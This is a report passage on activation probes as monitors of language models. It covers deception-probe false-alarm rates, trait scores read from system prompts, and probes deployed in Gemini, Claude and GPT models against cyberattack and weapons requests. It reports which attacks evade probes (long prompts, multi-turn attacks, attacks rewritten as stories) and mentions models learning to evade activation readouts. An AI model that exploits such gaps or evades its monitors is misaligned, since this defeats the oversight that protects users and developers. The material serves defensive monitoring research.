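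A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. At a 1% false-positive rate, the AgentDecept probe would catch only 19 of the 100 deceptive conversations and raise 999 false alarms, so the share of correct alarms would fall to 1.9%. That share depends on the ratio of the catch rate to the false-positive rate, which is about 28 at the 2% threshold and 19 at the 1% threshold. For half of its alarms to be correct, a probe that caught 57% of deceptive conversations could flag only about 0.06% of honest ones.

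A rate of one in 1,000 may be too high for some behaviours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol turns would break the company's harassment policy.

A second check can make these alarms useful. In the example, flagged conversations are about 28 times as likely to be deceptive as conversations in general. Suppose a language model reviews the 2,055 alarms and confirms 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. It would read only 2% of the traffic and confirm about 51 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about a third of the confirmed alarms would be correct.

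Developers also have to ensure that the false-alarm rate they measured holds in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) chose thresholds that should have kept the rate below a set limit with 95% confidence. On one set of agent tasks, the false-alarm rate on the test examples was 18.7% with a limit of 10%, and zero with a limit of 5%. On another set, 23 harmless examples were too few to set any threshold. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.05%, a developer would need to test a probe on about 6,000 independent harmless conversations, even if it raised no false alarms.

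Small numerical differences between computers matter much less. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes and varied the numerical precision and the number of requests the model processed at once. These variations changed only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts.

### Predicting traits from the system prompt

A monitor could also read the activations before the model writes anything. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes an interface that does this for people designing their own chatbots. Each of eight traits has a vector, which is Llama-3.2-3B's average activation over replies that express the trait minus its average over replies that express the opposite. The interface scores the chatbot on each trait by projecting the activation at the last token of its system prompt onto that trait's vector, and charts the scores before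 the conversation begins.

To test the trait scores, Karny and colleagues had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five requested levels. The R² between requested level and score was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. They attribute the hallucination result to that trait being harder to elicit consistently.

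These figures measure how well the scores match the instructions in the prompts, not the chatbot's later behaviour. A chatbot instructed to show maximum empathy can still become impatient in a long argument. The figures are probably also slightly too high, because Karny and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the layer. Shorter prompts got stronger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so the scores partly reflect prompt length.

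In a study of 80 people by Karny and colleagues, participants' predictions of how their chatbots would behave differed from the activation scores on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed, counting the two ends of a scale, such as empathetic and unempathetic, as separate traits. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their chatbots' behaviour, but the study compared the predictions with activations, so it doesn't show whether the predictions or the scores were closer to that behaviour. Participants who saw the chart trusted their chatbots more but revised their prompts no more often. Whether the extra trust is justified depends on how well the scores predict behaviour in conversation.

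### Signals that can be read but don't drive behaviour

Tiwari and colleagues found that, in a model told to answer wrongly, a truth probe can rely mostly on dictionary entries that have little effect on the answers. Ablating the probe's whole direction still flipped 18.1% of the answers. Ablating the 16 entries most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6.8%, while ablating 16 entries that ranked high on both alignment with the probe and the model's sensitivity to them flipped 12.1%.

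Ablating the 16 shared entries didn't make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, the ablation changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The entries seem to push the model towards saying "True" rather than telling the truth.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that similarly accurate probes can rely on different signals. They fitted logistic regressions that penalised large weights to different degrees. All were at least 98% accurate on the training data, but the least and most penalised probes shared only about four of their 30 most heavily weighted entries. Such probes would classify familiar examples the same way but might give different results on unfamiliar ones, much like the two probes that scored 0.986 and 0.080.

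Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detector overall on new data, while the difference between class averages gave the best direction for steering. For sycophancy, neither result held, possibly because of how the examples were built. In two of the three cases, the best layer for detection was 9 or 10 layers after the best layers for steering.

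Even successful steering mostly changed how the model judged a conversation. When Bajwa and Poesio steered the model strongly along the high-stakes direction, it became far more likely to call an ordinary conversation high-stakes. Its own replies hardly changed, rising from 1.7 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale of high-stakes behaviour. Such a direction could still be useful for monitoring, where the aim is to recognise the situation.

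Models can also come to evade activation readouts, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes several reports of probes failing under training pressure.

### Probes on live traffic

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have put activation probes into products. Their published accounts describe probes for harmful content, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognise prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. The table compares a linear probe, the more complex probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash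 as the language model checking prompts.

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
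| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. A 100-token request hidden in 900,000 tokens of code contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. Averaging would also dilute the signal from a brief change of character in a long conversation. The selected probe instead scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It also passes each activation through a small neural network and combines the results in ten different ways, so its score no longer depends on a single direction.

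Kramár and colleagues score each method by a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The error was 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a method can score this low and still miss many attacks. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) similarly found that combining probes with language-model monitors could match the performance of the monitors alone at a half to a third of the cost.

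Anthropic's system is similar. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens every exchange with Claude for content related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger check that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The first probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the full system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, so the second stage clears about 99% of what the first probe flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calls this month-long run a shadow deployment, which usually means the system processes live traffic without acting on its verdicts.

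The complete system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which used no probes. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to get past the complete system. Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. Relying on a probe alone may still be risky, since Google's selected probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

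Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is also deploying probes to flag possible misuse of Claude's cybersecurity abilities while the model generates a response. OpenAI runs activation classifiers for sensitive domains on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and these classifiers can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

Harmful content is easier to detect than a prompted value or persona. An expert can usually label a request for malware by reading it, and that label holds whatever character the model is playing. A developer labelling a prompted value has to know how the model would have answered without the prompt. The meaning of a fixed direction can also reverse during a conversation, as it did for the factuality probe. The published tests of the Assistant Axis as a measure of persona drift mostly used simulated users.

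A developer could run a persona probe on live traffic without acting on its alarms, to find out how often ordinary fiction, role-play and customer-service characters trigger it. This would add little delay. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, capturing one layer's activations did not measurably delay single requests and slowed batches of eight by 0.067%. Most of the effort would go into labelling enough conversations to tell which alarms were correct.
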